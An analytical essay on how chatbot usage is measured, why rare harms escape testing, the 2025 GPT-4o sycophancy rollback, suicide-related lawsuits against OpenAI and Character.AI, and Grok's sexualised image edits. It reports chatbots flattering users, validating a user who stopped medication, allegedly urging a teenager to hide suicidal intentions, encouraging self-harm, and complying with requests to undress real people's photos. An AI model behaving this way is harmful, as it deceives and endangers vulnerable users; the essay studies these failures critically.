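Developers can also look at how people use a system after its release. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI staff and academic economists, sorted users' messages by topic. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, 4.2% of messages concerned programming, 1.9% relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% games and role-play. At 2.5 billion messages a day, even 0.4% is 10 million messages.

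*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to study conversations with its model, Claude. The tool summarised a million conversations from free and paid consumer accounts and grouped similar ones together. Web and mobile app development was the largest broad category, with over 10% of conversations, and categories for writing, research and education had between 6% and 10% each. The broad categories contained thousands of smaller groups, including requests to interpret dreams, run a tabletop fantasy game and model city traffic.

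Something like a Zipf distribution would produce roughly this pattern of a few common uses and thousands of uncommon ones. Anthropic also found in a January 2026 report that usage "remains highly concentrated". This doesn't establish the exact shape of the curve, let alone that the list has a million entries, but it suggests that the narrow tool's pattern of 20 equally common uses describes a chatbot poorly.

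The records are least informative about the rarest uses. To protect privacy, Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. A use that appears once in ten million conversations would probably be absent from a sample of a million, and if it did appear, Clio would drop it. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and run studies of about 250,000 conversations each for outside researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially in future studies, according to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which will improve privacy but hide more of the unusual uses.

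The labels can also mislead, according to the appendix. If a researcher asks the tool to identify a problem in every conversation, it will produce one each time, however trivial. If the researcher asks about users' attitudes to running, the tool might label someone who wanted book recommendations as disliking exercise.

More recent data suggest that the mix of uses is changing. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes OpenAI's analysis of 100,000 conversations, which found that between July 2024 and December 2025 people used the consumer version more for personal tasks and less for work. A test based on the requests people made in 2024 would therefore have given too much weight to office work. Jones and colleagues' forecasts leave out this kind of change in use. OpenAI now updates its usage figures regularly, and by October 2026 its *Signals individual data* (2026)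 covered messages up to September.

### Why surveys and logs disagree about companionship

Companionship looks rare in records of conversations. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) analysed about 4.5 million conversations and found that 2.9% involved emotional or psychological needs, including requests for relationship advice, coaching or counselling. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. Anthropic says it did not design Claude for emotional support.

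A Gallup survey suggests that many young people use AI for advice or companionship. Of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

Both can be right, mainly because the surveys count people and the logs count conversations. If 100 young people each have 50 conversations with a chatbot in a month, and 33 of them turn to it for company once, a survey will find that 33% have used it as a companion. The logs will show 33 such conversations out of 5,000, or about 0.7%.

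Figures from a single company show the same effect on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, but 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The share of users was therefore five times the share of messages.

The two sources also cover different people and products. Anthropic's analysis included only adults who used Claude, whereas Gallup's respondents were as young as 15 and could have been thinking of any chatbot, including those sold as companions. Anthropic's data would not include, for example, a teenager who talks to an invented character on Character.AI every night. Anthropic cautions that usage patterns may be very different on products built for role-play or companionship.

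Survey results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 10% of American adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice, but only 4% for company. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had "social interactions" with language models. *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that nearly half of people aged 11 to 25 surveyed in four European countries said they had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. Somebody who once asked a chatbot how to apologise to a friend might answer yes to the European question and no to Pew's question about company.

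Classifying conversations has similar problems. Anthropic noticed that long coaching or counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship, although the person had come for something else. A label for the whole conversation can miss that change. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people sought personal guidance in about 6% of conversations. That figure can't be compared directly with the 2.9% from the year before, because the new category included questions about money, health and careers, and Anthropic had filtered the sample for unique users, which gave heavy users less weight.

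The share of conversations is useful to a developer deciding how much of its traffic to test for companionship. But it is a badly misleading guide to how many people might come to depend on a chatbot, and the surveys are better for that despite their loose wording. Neither shows whether the companionship does harm. Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness in Gallup's study, but the researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to the AI or using the AI had made them lonelier.

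### A small share of a very large number

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so this came to about 1.2 million people a week, as the Australian Psychological Society calculated in *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. At the same rate, 1.2 billion weekly users would include about 1.8 million such people.

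The estimate is uncertain because such conversations are rare. OpenAI compares the difficulty to screening for an uncommon disease. If one person in 10,000 is ill and a test is right 99% of the time, it will flag about 100 healthy people for every sick one. A detector that wrongly flagged one ChatGPT user in 1,000 would produce 800,000 false alarms a week among 800 million users. The detector can also miss people who express their intentions indirectly. The estimate counts people who bring these thoughts to ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT caused them.

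This use is far more common than the one-in-ten-million use that a small test would almost certainly miss. At a rate of 0.15% a week, 1,000 representative testers would have a 78% chance of including at least one such person in the first week, and 10,000 testers would include about 15. A test with far fewer than a billion users could therefore show that people in despair would talk to a chatbot, and OpenAI already had safety measures for suicide and self-harm before it published the estimate.

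With a larger audience, more people depend on the answer. If ChatGPT responded badly to just one in 100 of the 1.2 million, a rate chosen only for illustration, 12,000 people a week would get a bad response. A test with 10,000 users would probably contain no such response, because it would include only about 15 people at risk. A company could therefore know that people will use its product in this way, test it, see nothing go wrong, and still give thousands of them bad responses every week.

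## Whether companies foresaw the harmful uses

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them at the expense of the truth or their interests. A small test can miss a fault that appears in one sensitive conversation in 100, but this fault was not rare. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in some detail what went wrong. Few AI companies have described a mistake of their own so fully, so this is a good case for asking whether a harmful surprise was unforeseeable, foreseeable but unforeseen, or foreseen but accepted.

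### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users quickly noticed the change, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of their reports. ChatGPT praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick. When a user claimed they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

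The fault came from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers. OpenAI scores each answer on several signals, including whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

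Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose somebody tells ChatGPT that they are leaving a steady job to sell candles. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a gushing answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the frank answer scores higher. If user ratings make up 30% of the total, the gushing answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards gushing. The order flips once ratings reach about 29% of the total, so a fairly small adjustment can reverse what the model learns, even though nobody at the company wanted it to flatter users.

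Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which put fixed sets of questions to the model on subjects like maths and coding and also examine its personality. The results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, which compared the ratings and habits of a small number of users trying the new version with those of people using the old one. Those trying the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI also has expert testers who spend time talking to each new model. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and several were more concerned about its tone and style. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company released the model because of the good test results, despite the testers' unease, and later said this was "the wrong call".

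The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the fault, because it relied heavily on user approval, which the training had just increased. Testing 100 times as many users would probably have produced the same misleading result with greater statistical confidence. Adding testers helps a company find rare uses and faults, but not faults that the testers like.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as expected. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

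### What OpenAI already knew

OpenAI wrote that one of the biggest lessons was how much people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which was "something we didn't see as much even a year ago". It added that this use had not been a primary focus.

OpenAI had described a very similar risk eight months before the update. The GPT-4o System Card, the safety document it published for the model in August 2024, has a section on emotional reliance. It reports that people in early testing used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as telling it that this was their last day together. OpenAI warned that users might form social relationships with AI and feel less need for other people, and said the subject needed more study. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published some of that research, which found that people who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be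 lonelier and more dependent on it.

Researchers also knew that training on approval could produce flattery. Georgetown Law describes a 2023 Anthropic study of preference models, which developers train to predict which answers people will like and then use to score a chatbot's answers. The researchers tested these models on 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanoes form mountains. The models often scored a well-written answer that endorsed the misconception above a more accurate one. OpenAI thinks something very similar happened to GPT-4o two years later.

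OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, already ruled out sycophancy, and the company says it had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". It was also researching emotional reliance and mirroring (a model's tendency to reflect a user's mood or views), but had not yet added either to its pre-launch checks.

A basic test for sycophancy would not have been hard to build. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, so a tester can ask each question twice, once with a mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the facts change. Public datasets for such tests already existed. After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

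### Sorting the mistakes

Nearly all of this was foreseeable. The likeliest exception is the combined effect of the changes. Each had looked beneficial individually, and OpenAI probably could not have calculated what they would do together. But the company merges such changes into a single model and evaluates that model before launch, so it could have found the problem by testing for it, even without predicting it. That training results are hard to predict is a reason to test more widely, and it excuses a harmful release only if no reasonable test would have revealed the problem.

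The sycophancy was therefore unforeseen. OpenAI knew about the danger in general but did not check for it in this update. It similarly failed to prepare for people seeking personal advice, though that failure is partly defensible. Knowing that some people grow attached to a chatbot is different from knowing that a great many have begun to ask it how to live, and this use may have grown quickly. Still, OpenAI could have tracked this growth in its own records.

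The decision to launch comes closest to accepting a foreseen harm. People whose job was to notice when a model seemed wrong had told OpenAI that this one did, and the company launched it anyway. But they had not warned that the model would congratulate people for giving up their medication. Launching despite a vague doubt is less serious than launching despite a specific expected harm, but the doubt was a good reason to spend another week investigating.

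The commercial explanation has the most support of the three. A thumbs-up shows that a customer is pleased, and any company that sells subscriptions has a reason to reward whatever earns one. OpenAI justified the launch by citing the positive reactions of users who had tried the model, and did not mention AGI in its account. But the motive is not purely commercial, because user ratings are also an easy way to learn what makes an assistant useful, which a laboratory trying to build AGI would want to know even if it had no customers.

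ChatGPT's uptake explains the spread of personal advice. It also explains why choosing one default personality is difficult, since ChatGPT had 500 million users a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Uptake doesn't explain the flattery, because the updated model would have flattered even a single user.

What OpenAI chose to test gives some support to the goal explanation. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and for its most advanced models the company also checked for severe dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI described its review of a model's general behaviour as less robust. People who expect AGI tend to worry about catastrophes, and a company preoccupied with them may take less care over how a chatbot talks to a lonely person. This is only a possibility, since OpenAI had the resources to test for both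 kinds of harm, and a company not aiming at AGI might have tested for neither.

The episode also shows how iterative deployment works in practice. OpenAI concluded that it can't predict every problem and that real use helps it find the subtler ones. On that view the policy worked, because the company saw a fault and corrected it within a week. But the people who found the fault had not volunteered to look for it, and they didn't know the model had changed, because OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance.

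### What the law counts as foreseeable

Courts ask a similar question when they decide who should pay for an injury. A manufacturer can be liable for harm from a use it never intended but could have foreseen. For instance, people open paint tins with screwdrivers, so a screwdriver maker has to allow for this whatever it prints on the packet. European product rules also take account of foreseeable misuse.

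The main lawsuit over harm from GPT-4o, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), is in a California court, and the complaint sets out the state's tests for liability. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits. A manufacturer must warn consumers about dangers it knew of, or could have known of from the science and technology of the time. The plaintiffs also argue that OpenAI was negligent, meaning it did not take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm.

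Manufacturers sometimes argue that the customer misused the product. Under California's standard jury instructions, this is a complete defence only if the misuse was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Showing that the company did not foresee the misuse is therefore not enough. If the company foresaw the harm and accepted it, a jury can also award punitive damages for consciously disregarding people's safety.

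Whether a harmful use counts as foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. Nobody could have predicted exactly what a particular boy would type on a particular night, but it was easy to predict that some teenagers would confide in a chatbot. Defendants usually prefer the narrow description and plaintiffs the broad one.

Gebru and Torres treat the lack of a defined purpose as an engineering problem, but it also creates a legal problem for companies. If someone asks a dictation tool for advice about grief, its maker can argue that the tool wasn't intended for that. A company that offers an assistant for almost anything can't easily make that argument, and has to rely on a list of prohibited uses in its terms of service.

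### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it within a few months. They also allege that it later discussed methods of suicide with him, urged him to hide his intentions from his family and offered to draft a note. They say his death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

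According to the Raines, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but ChatGPT never ended a conversation with him. They contrast this with its refusal to reproduce copyrighted books. They also allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch up to May 13, 2024, the day before a Google event, and that this left the company one week to do safety testing planned to take months.

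They also allege that OpenAI originally tested GPT-4o with single questions, which they infer from a document the company published with a later model, GPT-5. GPT-4o got a perfect score on requests for instructions about self-harm in single-question tests, but only 73.5% in conversations with several turns. If they are right, OpenAI had foreseen that people would ask about suicide but had not tested for the way a troubled teenager would probably ask, over a long series of conversations.

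Two other statements that the family quotes were made after Adam died and don't show what OpenAI knew while he was using ChatGPT. OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but it was describing the April 25 update, which came out two weeks after his death. Altman said that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet" on a podcast in July 2025, while discussing whether such conversations should be legally confidential. The system card of August 2024 is much better evidence, because OpenAI published it a month before Adam began using ChatGPT.

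The Raines blame the rushed launch on competition with Google and on OpenAI's wish to dominate the market. They say the company abandoned its safety mission to win. If they prove their case, it would support the view that commercial pressure causes risky deployments more than the view that aiming at artificial general intelligence does.

OpenAI's lawyers responded in November 2025 by denying that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death, Carrier Management reported. They said that it had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it. Futurism quoted their argument that if anything to do with ChatGPT was a cause, it was Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that the company was blaming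 Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

The phrase "unforeseeable use" is weak evidence of what OpenAI believed, because lawyers routinely list every defence that might apply. It is also hard to reconcile with the company's other statements. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that its pre-launch checks included questions about suicide. And if ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources more than 100 times, its developers must have expected some users to need them. The company's argument that ChatGPT did not cause his death is more substantial, but a court could accept it and still find that the use was foreseeable.

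### The lawsuits that followed

In February 2026, a California Superior Court judge grouped the Raines' suit with 11 others so that one judge could manage them together (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused challenges to the complaints until a judge took charge of the group, which delayed any test of the families' legal theories. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

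MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that lawyers who brought seven of these cases claim OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". OpenAI's own account of the April 2025 update suggests that the company missed the problem. If documents showed that it had received such warnings before the model's original launch in May 2024, GPT-4o's sycophancy would count as foreseen but accepted, rather than unforeseen. The families can also argue that the whole industry had public notice of the danger from October 2024, when Character.AI became the first chatbot company to face a wrongful-death suit.

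One of the newest cases involves a use that was harder to foresee. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT about philosophy. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental health problems and that the chatbot led him to believe life was suffering. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A company testing for dangerous conversations would look for talk of self-harm and could mistake a discussion of Aristotle for homework. If the family's account is accurate, a reasonable company could have missed this danger more easily than the one in the Raine case, although it might still have asked how hours of bleak philosophy could affect a teenager.

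Lawsuits over two mass shootings depend on what OpenAI knew about particular users. A woman who sued over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow of a man who died there has argued in court that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company, Law360 reported in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A survivor filed another federal suit in August 2026, which Sutton (2026) describes in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

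Families in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where a school shooting took place in February 2026, allege that OpenAI did have a warning. They say it had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the police (Michigan Public, 2026). Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that thirty more people who were at the school, including students and teachers, sued in September.

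In cases like these, what a company foresaw at launch matters less than what it learns afterwards. A developer that watches for dangerous conversations will find some, and can then no longer claim ignorance. Developers therefore have an incentive not to look, like the drug company in Gebru's comparison that avoids testing for side effects. A court could reduce that incentive by also holding companies responsible for what they would have found if they had looked.

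State governments have mostly taken a different approach. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and a federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their examples range from encouraging suicide to giving poor tax advice, and the states describe some models' sycophancy as a way of making users dependent. Iowa also makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents.

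To prove deception, the states may not have to show that OpenAI could have predicted each harmful use, only that it described ChatGPT as safer than it was. A company that can't foresee how people will use its product is in a poor position to promise parents that the product is safe. An investigation by 42 state attorneys general may produce more evidence about what OpenAI knew. They demanded records in June on subjects including sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

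By the start of December 2026, no court appeared to have decided whether any of these uses was foreseeable. The rulings had been about procedure, such as which court should hear Florida's case. In another ruling, a federal judge let a suit against OpenAI continue despite a similar one in a state court, Courthouse News reported.

### A misuse that people had long predicted

In early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women, and some of children, so that they appeared in bikinis or underwear. Grok complied, often in public replies. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X. X first limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them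 in revealing clothes.

This misuse was easy to predict. In 2019 a programmer released DeepNude, an app that used AI to turn photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. He withdrew it within days, saying that if 500,000 people used it, the probability of misuse was too high. That same year, the research company Deeptrace found that 96% of the deepfake videos it had counted online were nonconsensual pornography. xAI also received a more direct warning. After it gave Grok's image and video generator a "spicy" setting for sexual content in August 2025, consumer groups asked American regulators to investigate.

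The misuse was therefore foreseeable. Whether xAI foresaw and accepted it can only be inferred, since nobody outside the company knows what its staff discussed, but after that warning it is hard to believe that the possibility had not occurred to them. OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o was more forgivable, because flattery was a side effect of training and user ratings concealed it. The people who misused Grok stated what they wanted in plain words, so xAI could have refused such requests before the launch, and it did restrict them once governments objected.

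The case gives little support to the idea that aiming at AGI causes such harm. DeepNude produced the same kind of picture, though it did only one thing and its developer was not trying to build AGI. The number of users matters more here, because an image editor built into a large social network will reach many people who want to humiliate someone and will give them an audience. xAI and X, which Musk also controls, chose to put the editor there. DeepNude's programmer had considered the same risk with a much smaller audience and taken his app down.

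## Companies with and without the goal of AGI

DeepNude was a small app by a single programmer, but the commercial explanation also covers systems as general as ChatGPT. According to this explanation, businesses would have built such systems, and released them hastily, even if nobody in the industry had wanted AGI. If so, companies that never aimed at AGI should cause many of the same surprises, and giving up the goal should not make a company much safer.

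### Why one model is cheaper than many

A general model can save money by spreading its training cost over many tasks. As an invented example, suppose each narrow AI tool, such as one that sorts customer complaints, costs $400,000 to build, including $100,000 for testing. A general model costs $10 million to train and $20,000 to adapt to each task. For ten tasks, the narrow tools cost $4 million and the general model costs $10.2 million. For 100 tasks, the narrow tools cost $40 million and the general model costs $12 million.

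That comparison makes the general model look cheaper than it is, because nobody has tested it on any of its tasks. If the company spends $100,000 testing each one, as it did with the narrow tools, the general model costs $22 million for 100 tasks. This is still far less than $40 million, so even a company that tests carefully has good reason to prefer the general model. But testing is now about 45% of the total, compared with 25% for the narrow tools, so it is more tempting to cut.

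Ganguli and colleagues gave a small example of how easily researchers can apply a general model to a new task. They tested language models of increasing size as recommendation systems, which suggest what a customer might want next. Larger models did better at a simple version of this task, with little effort from the researchers and hardly any training data for it, although companies normally build specialised programs for the purpose.

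"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" attributes the building of large models to economic, scientific and prestige motives. A company can have all three without wanting AGI. The economic motive is strong because a company can sometimes estimate the return on a larger model as well as its cost. This is possible when a valuable ability improves steadily as the model gets better at predicting text. Managers find such a project easier to approve than research with an open-ended budget and an unknown result. Scientists want large models to study and to try new algorithms on. A company with an impressive model can also recruit better researchers, sell more of its other services and appeal to national pride.

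The same motives can explain hasty releases. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that these motives give companies strong reasons to deploy models despite great uncertainty about what the models can do, and that the industry had no shared standards for deploying them safely. One of their examples of harm is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016, when the company was hardly racing to AGI. Microsoft had not examined Tay properly, and the chatbot soon produced hateful messages.

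### Who followed GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020. Ganguli and colleagues compiled a timeline showing that other developers announced a burst of language models of similar size about a year later. AI21 Labs in Israel, Naver in South Korea, and Baidu, Huawei and Inspur in China each built one. Google announced two, its sister company DeepMind announced one, and Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia built one together.

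DeepMind wanted AGI, and Microsoft was already OpenAI's main backer. The timeline doesn't give the others' motives, but most had businesses that could explain their interest. Baidu, Naver and Google run search engines, which a better language model could improve. Inspur sells servers and Nvidia sells chips, so a giant model is good advertising for the hardware that trained it. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that companies had strong economic reasons to build models of this size and wanted the prestige of announcing them.

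But all of these companies had seen GPT-3 work. Suppose a model costs $5 million to build and will earn $10 million if it is useful. If managers think it has a 30% chance of success, they expect to earn $3 million and turn it down. After a competitor shows that the method works, they might raise their estimate to 80%, expect to earn $8 million and go ahead. A company that wants AGI may value success at much more than $10 million, so it would build the model even at 30%. If this is roughly what happened, commercial motives explain the followers' decisions better than the leader's.

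But companies with ordinary businesses had already made several of the necessary discoveries. Researchers at Baidu reported in 2017 that the performance of AI models improved predictably as they grew. In the same year, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design used by GPT-3 and nearly all later chatbots. Noam Shazeer, one of its inventors, says that his colleague Daniel De Freitas had built an impressive chatbot at Google by 2019 or 2020. Without OpenAI, somebody else would probably have combined these advances within a few years.

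Commercial motives can delay a model's public release as well as hurry it, depending on what the company already sells. Ganguli and colleagues' timeline shows when companies announced their models, but some companies did not release theirs to the public. In Shazeer and Wang (2023), *Universally Accessible Intelligence*, an interview with one of his investors, Shazeer said that De Freitas's chatbot was a sensation inside Google, but that large companies faced "too much brand risk" ever to launch anything fun. A company with a profitable search engine has much more to lose than a start-up if its chatbot insults people.

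The pursuit of AGI probably did more to hasten the first very large models and the first popular chatbots than to make them general. Businesses wanted general models anyway, but established companies were slower to invest heavily in them and more nervous about giving the public access.

### Character.AI under its founders

Shazeer and De Freitas left Google and founded Character.AI in November 2021. The company began by aiming at AGI and later gave up that goal while continuing to run the same product, which makes it the closest thing to a before-and-after test of whether aiming at AGI causes unanticipated and risky deployments.

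The website opened to the public in autumn 2022. According to a TIME profile of Shazeer, the original idea was to personalise chatbots for particular uses, and the early ones included travel planners, language tutors and coding instructors. Users could also make their own characters, and within about a year they had made more than 18 million. Many of these characters were absurd or sexual, and many users wanted company. The firm said 3.5 million people were chatting with its characters for an average of two hours a day.

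Shazeer did not mind that he hadn't predicted this. He told TIME that the best uses were "things we haven't thought of yet", that the company's job was to give billions of people something versatile, and that individuals could work out what was valuable. The uptake explanation fits what followed, since users did invent the uses, but the company had invited them to do so as a matter of policy.

In September 2023 Shazeer told Sarah Wang, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, why he had started with imaginary friends. He called loneliness "a cool first use case for AGI". He said an AI doctor would take much longer to launch, because the company would have to be very careful about false information, "but friends you can do really fast". A friend that makes things up is only entertainment, he said. He wanted to push the technology ahead now, "not in 5 years when we solve all the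 problems".

Wang asked Shazeer why he preferred one model for everything when other start-ups were choosing a single purpose, such as mental health or education. Shazeer answered that working on a particular use tempts engineers to write rules that won't generalise. He wanted Character.AI to be "an AGI company and a product-first company", and had picked a product that would force the company to work on things that generalise.

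This interview gives unusually direct support to both parts of the goal explanation. Shazeer kept the model broad because he wanted AGI, even though narrower start-ups were also seeking investment, and he chose a product partly because he could launch it without waiting for the safety work that medicine would require. He also had commercial reasons. He noted that entertainment was worth about $2 trillion a year, and he had concluded at Google that the way to attract money for much larger models was to build a hugely valuable application. He was also speaking to an investor, who probably liked to hear about AGI.

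A year later, Shazeer sounded less committed to AGI. In *Character.AI's Noam Shazeer on what we know about AI* (Garfinkle, 2024), he said he didn't know that he "particularly" cared about AGI in the sense of something that can do absolutely everything a person can. But he also said he wanted Character.AI to be where people came to do things they couldn't have imagined a year before, so he still wanted an open-ended system, even if he cared little for that definition of AGI.

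Users didn't keep to his distinction between a friend and a doctor. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes characters on the site that presented themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. Pennsylvania later sued the company, alleging that its chatbots practised medicine unlawfully. Character.AI had avoided the delays of launching a medical product, but anyone could make one with the same model and text box. The system is a clear example of what Gebru and Torres call unscoped.

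The company foresaw some of the danger, at least in general terms, and accepted it. It put a banner in chats warning that everything characters say is made up and used software to monitor for sexual conversations, and Shazeer told TIME that it designed its bots not to encourage self-harm. TIME also reported that he knew of the risks of dependency and bad advice but thought the benefits outweighed them.

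In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after long and intimate conversations with characters on the site. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October.

### After the company gave up AGI

In August 2024, before Garcia sued, Google rehired Character.AI's founders and licensed the company's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion. Dominic Perella, who took over temporarily, said that the company had largely stopped trying to build its own large language models (Durán, *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal*). He attributed the change to cost rather than safety, saying that training the most advanced models had become "insanely expensive". He also said that employees had been divided between those who wanted to train such models and those who had come to work on a consumer product, and that the second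 group had won.

Karandeep Anand, a former Meta executive who became Character.AI's chief executive in June 2025, was more explicit. He told Wired that the company "gave up" on its founders' aspirations, Futurism reported. It now relied more on freely available models from other companies, including Meta's Llama and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its new purpose was entertainment. In a CNN interview (2025), Anand described people creating stories and conversations for fun instead of scrolling through social media.

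Character.AI's product changed less than the company's description of it. Anand insisted to Wired that Character.AI was mainly for role-play and wasn't a companion app. Yet in August he told the Financial Times that people would have "AI friends" and use what they learned from them in real conversations, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI CEO Envisions Future With ‘AI Friends’*. Shazeer had called AI friends the first use of AGI.

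Disturbing conversations also continued after Garcia filed her suit. Futurism's reporters found characters, open to minors, that groomed users, promoted eating disorders or simulated real school shootings. Kentucky's attorney general sued in January 2026 over conversations from 2025. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes the examples that became public that October. One chatbot allegedly told a user worried about their weight to "starve yourself for a week or two". Another allegedly suggested new places to cut to a user thinking about self-harm. The complaint doesn't give these users' ages, though it states that some of those involved were children.

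On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. It limited them to two hours a day in the meantime and introduced a system for checking ages. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company said it was responding at least partly to regulators' questions. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was investigating Character.AI and six other companies, and several families were suing Character.AI. In 2026, Oberoi tried and failed to reproduce the chatbot behaviour described in the Kentucky case.

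### What the timing shows

The company ended open-ended chat for teenagers about 15 months after its founders left. It made this change, its largest, after a year of lawsuits and bad publicity and during a federal inquiry, and it gave regulators' questions as a reason. Futurism likewise describes the company's earlier safety updates as responses to legal action and reporting. If the goal of building AGI had been what kept teenagers at risk, the company should have protected them better soon after it dropped that goal.

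This is fairly good evidence that abandoning the goal of AGI does not by itself make a product safer, but much weaker evidence that the goal never mattered, because the founders had already built the product and attracted its audience. Perella inherited about 20 million monthly users, most of them aged 13 to 25, and would have lost many of them by closing the product or giving it a narrow purpose. Aiming at AGI could have led the founders to create a risky product that their successors then kept for the money.

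Nobody has published the rate of harmful conversations before and after the change, either. The evidence comes from lawsuits and from journalists, who looked much harder at the company after October 2024 than before, so the rate could have fallen in early 2025 while the number of reported cases rose. Outsiders can therefore tell when the company made its decisions much more reliably than they can tell when the danger to its users changed.

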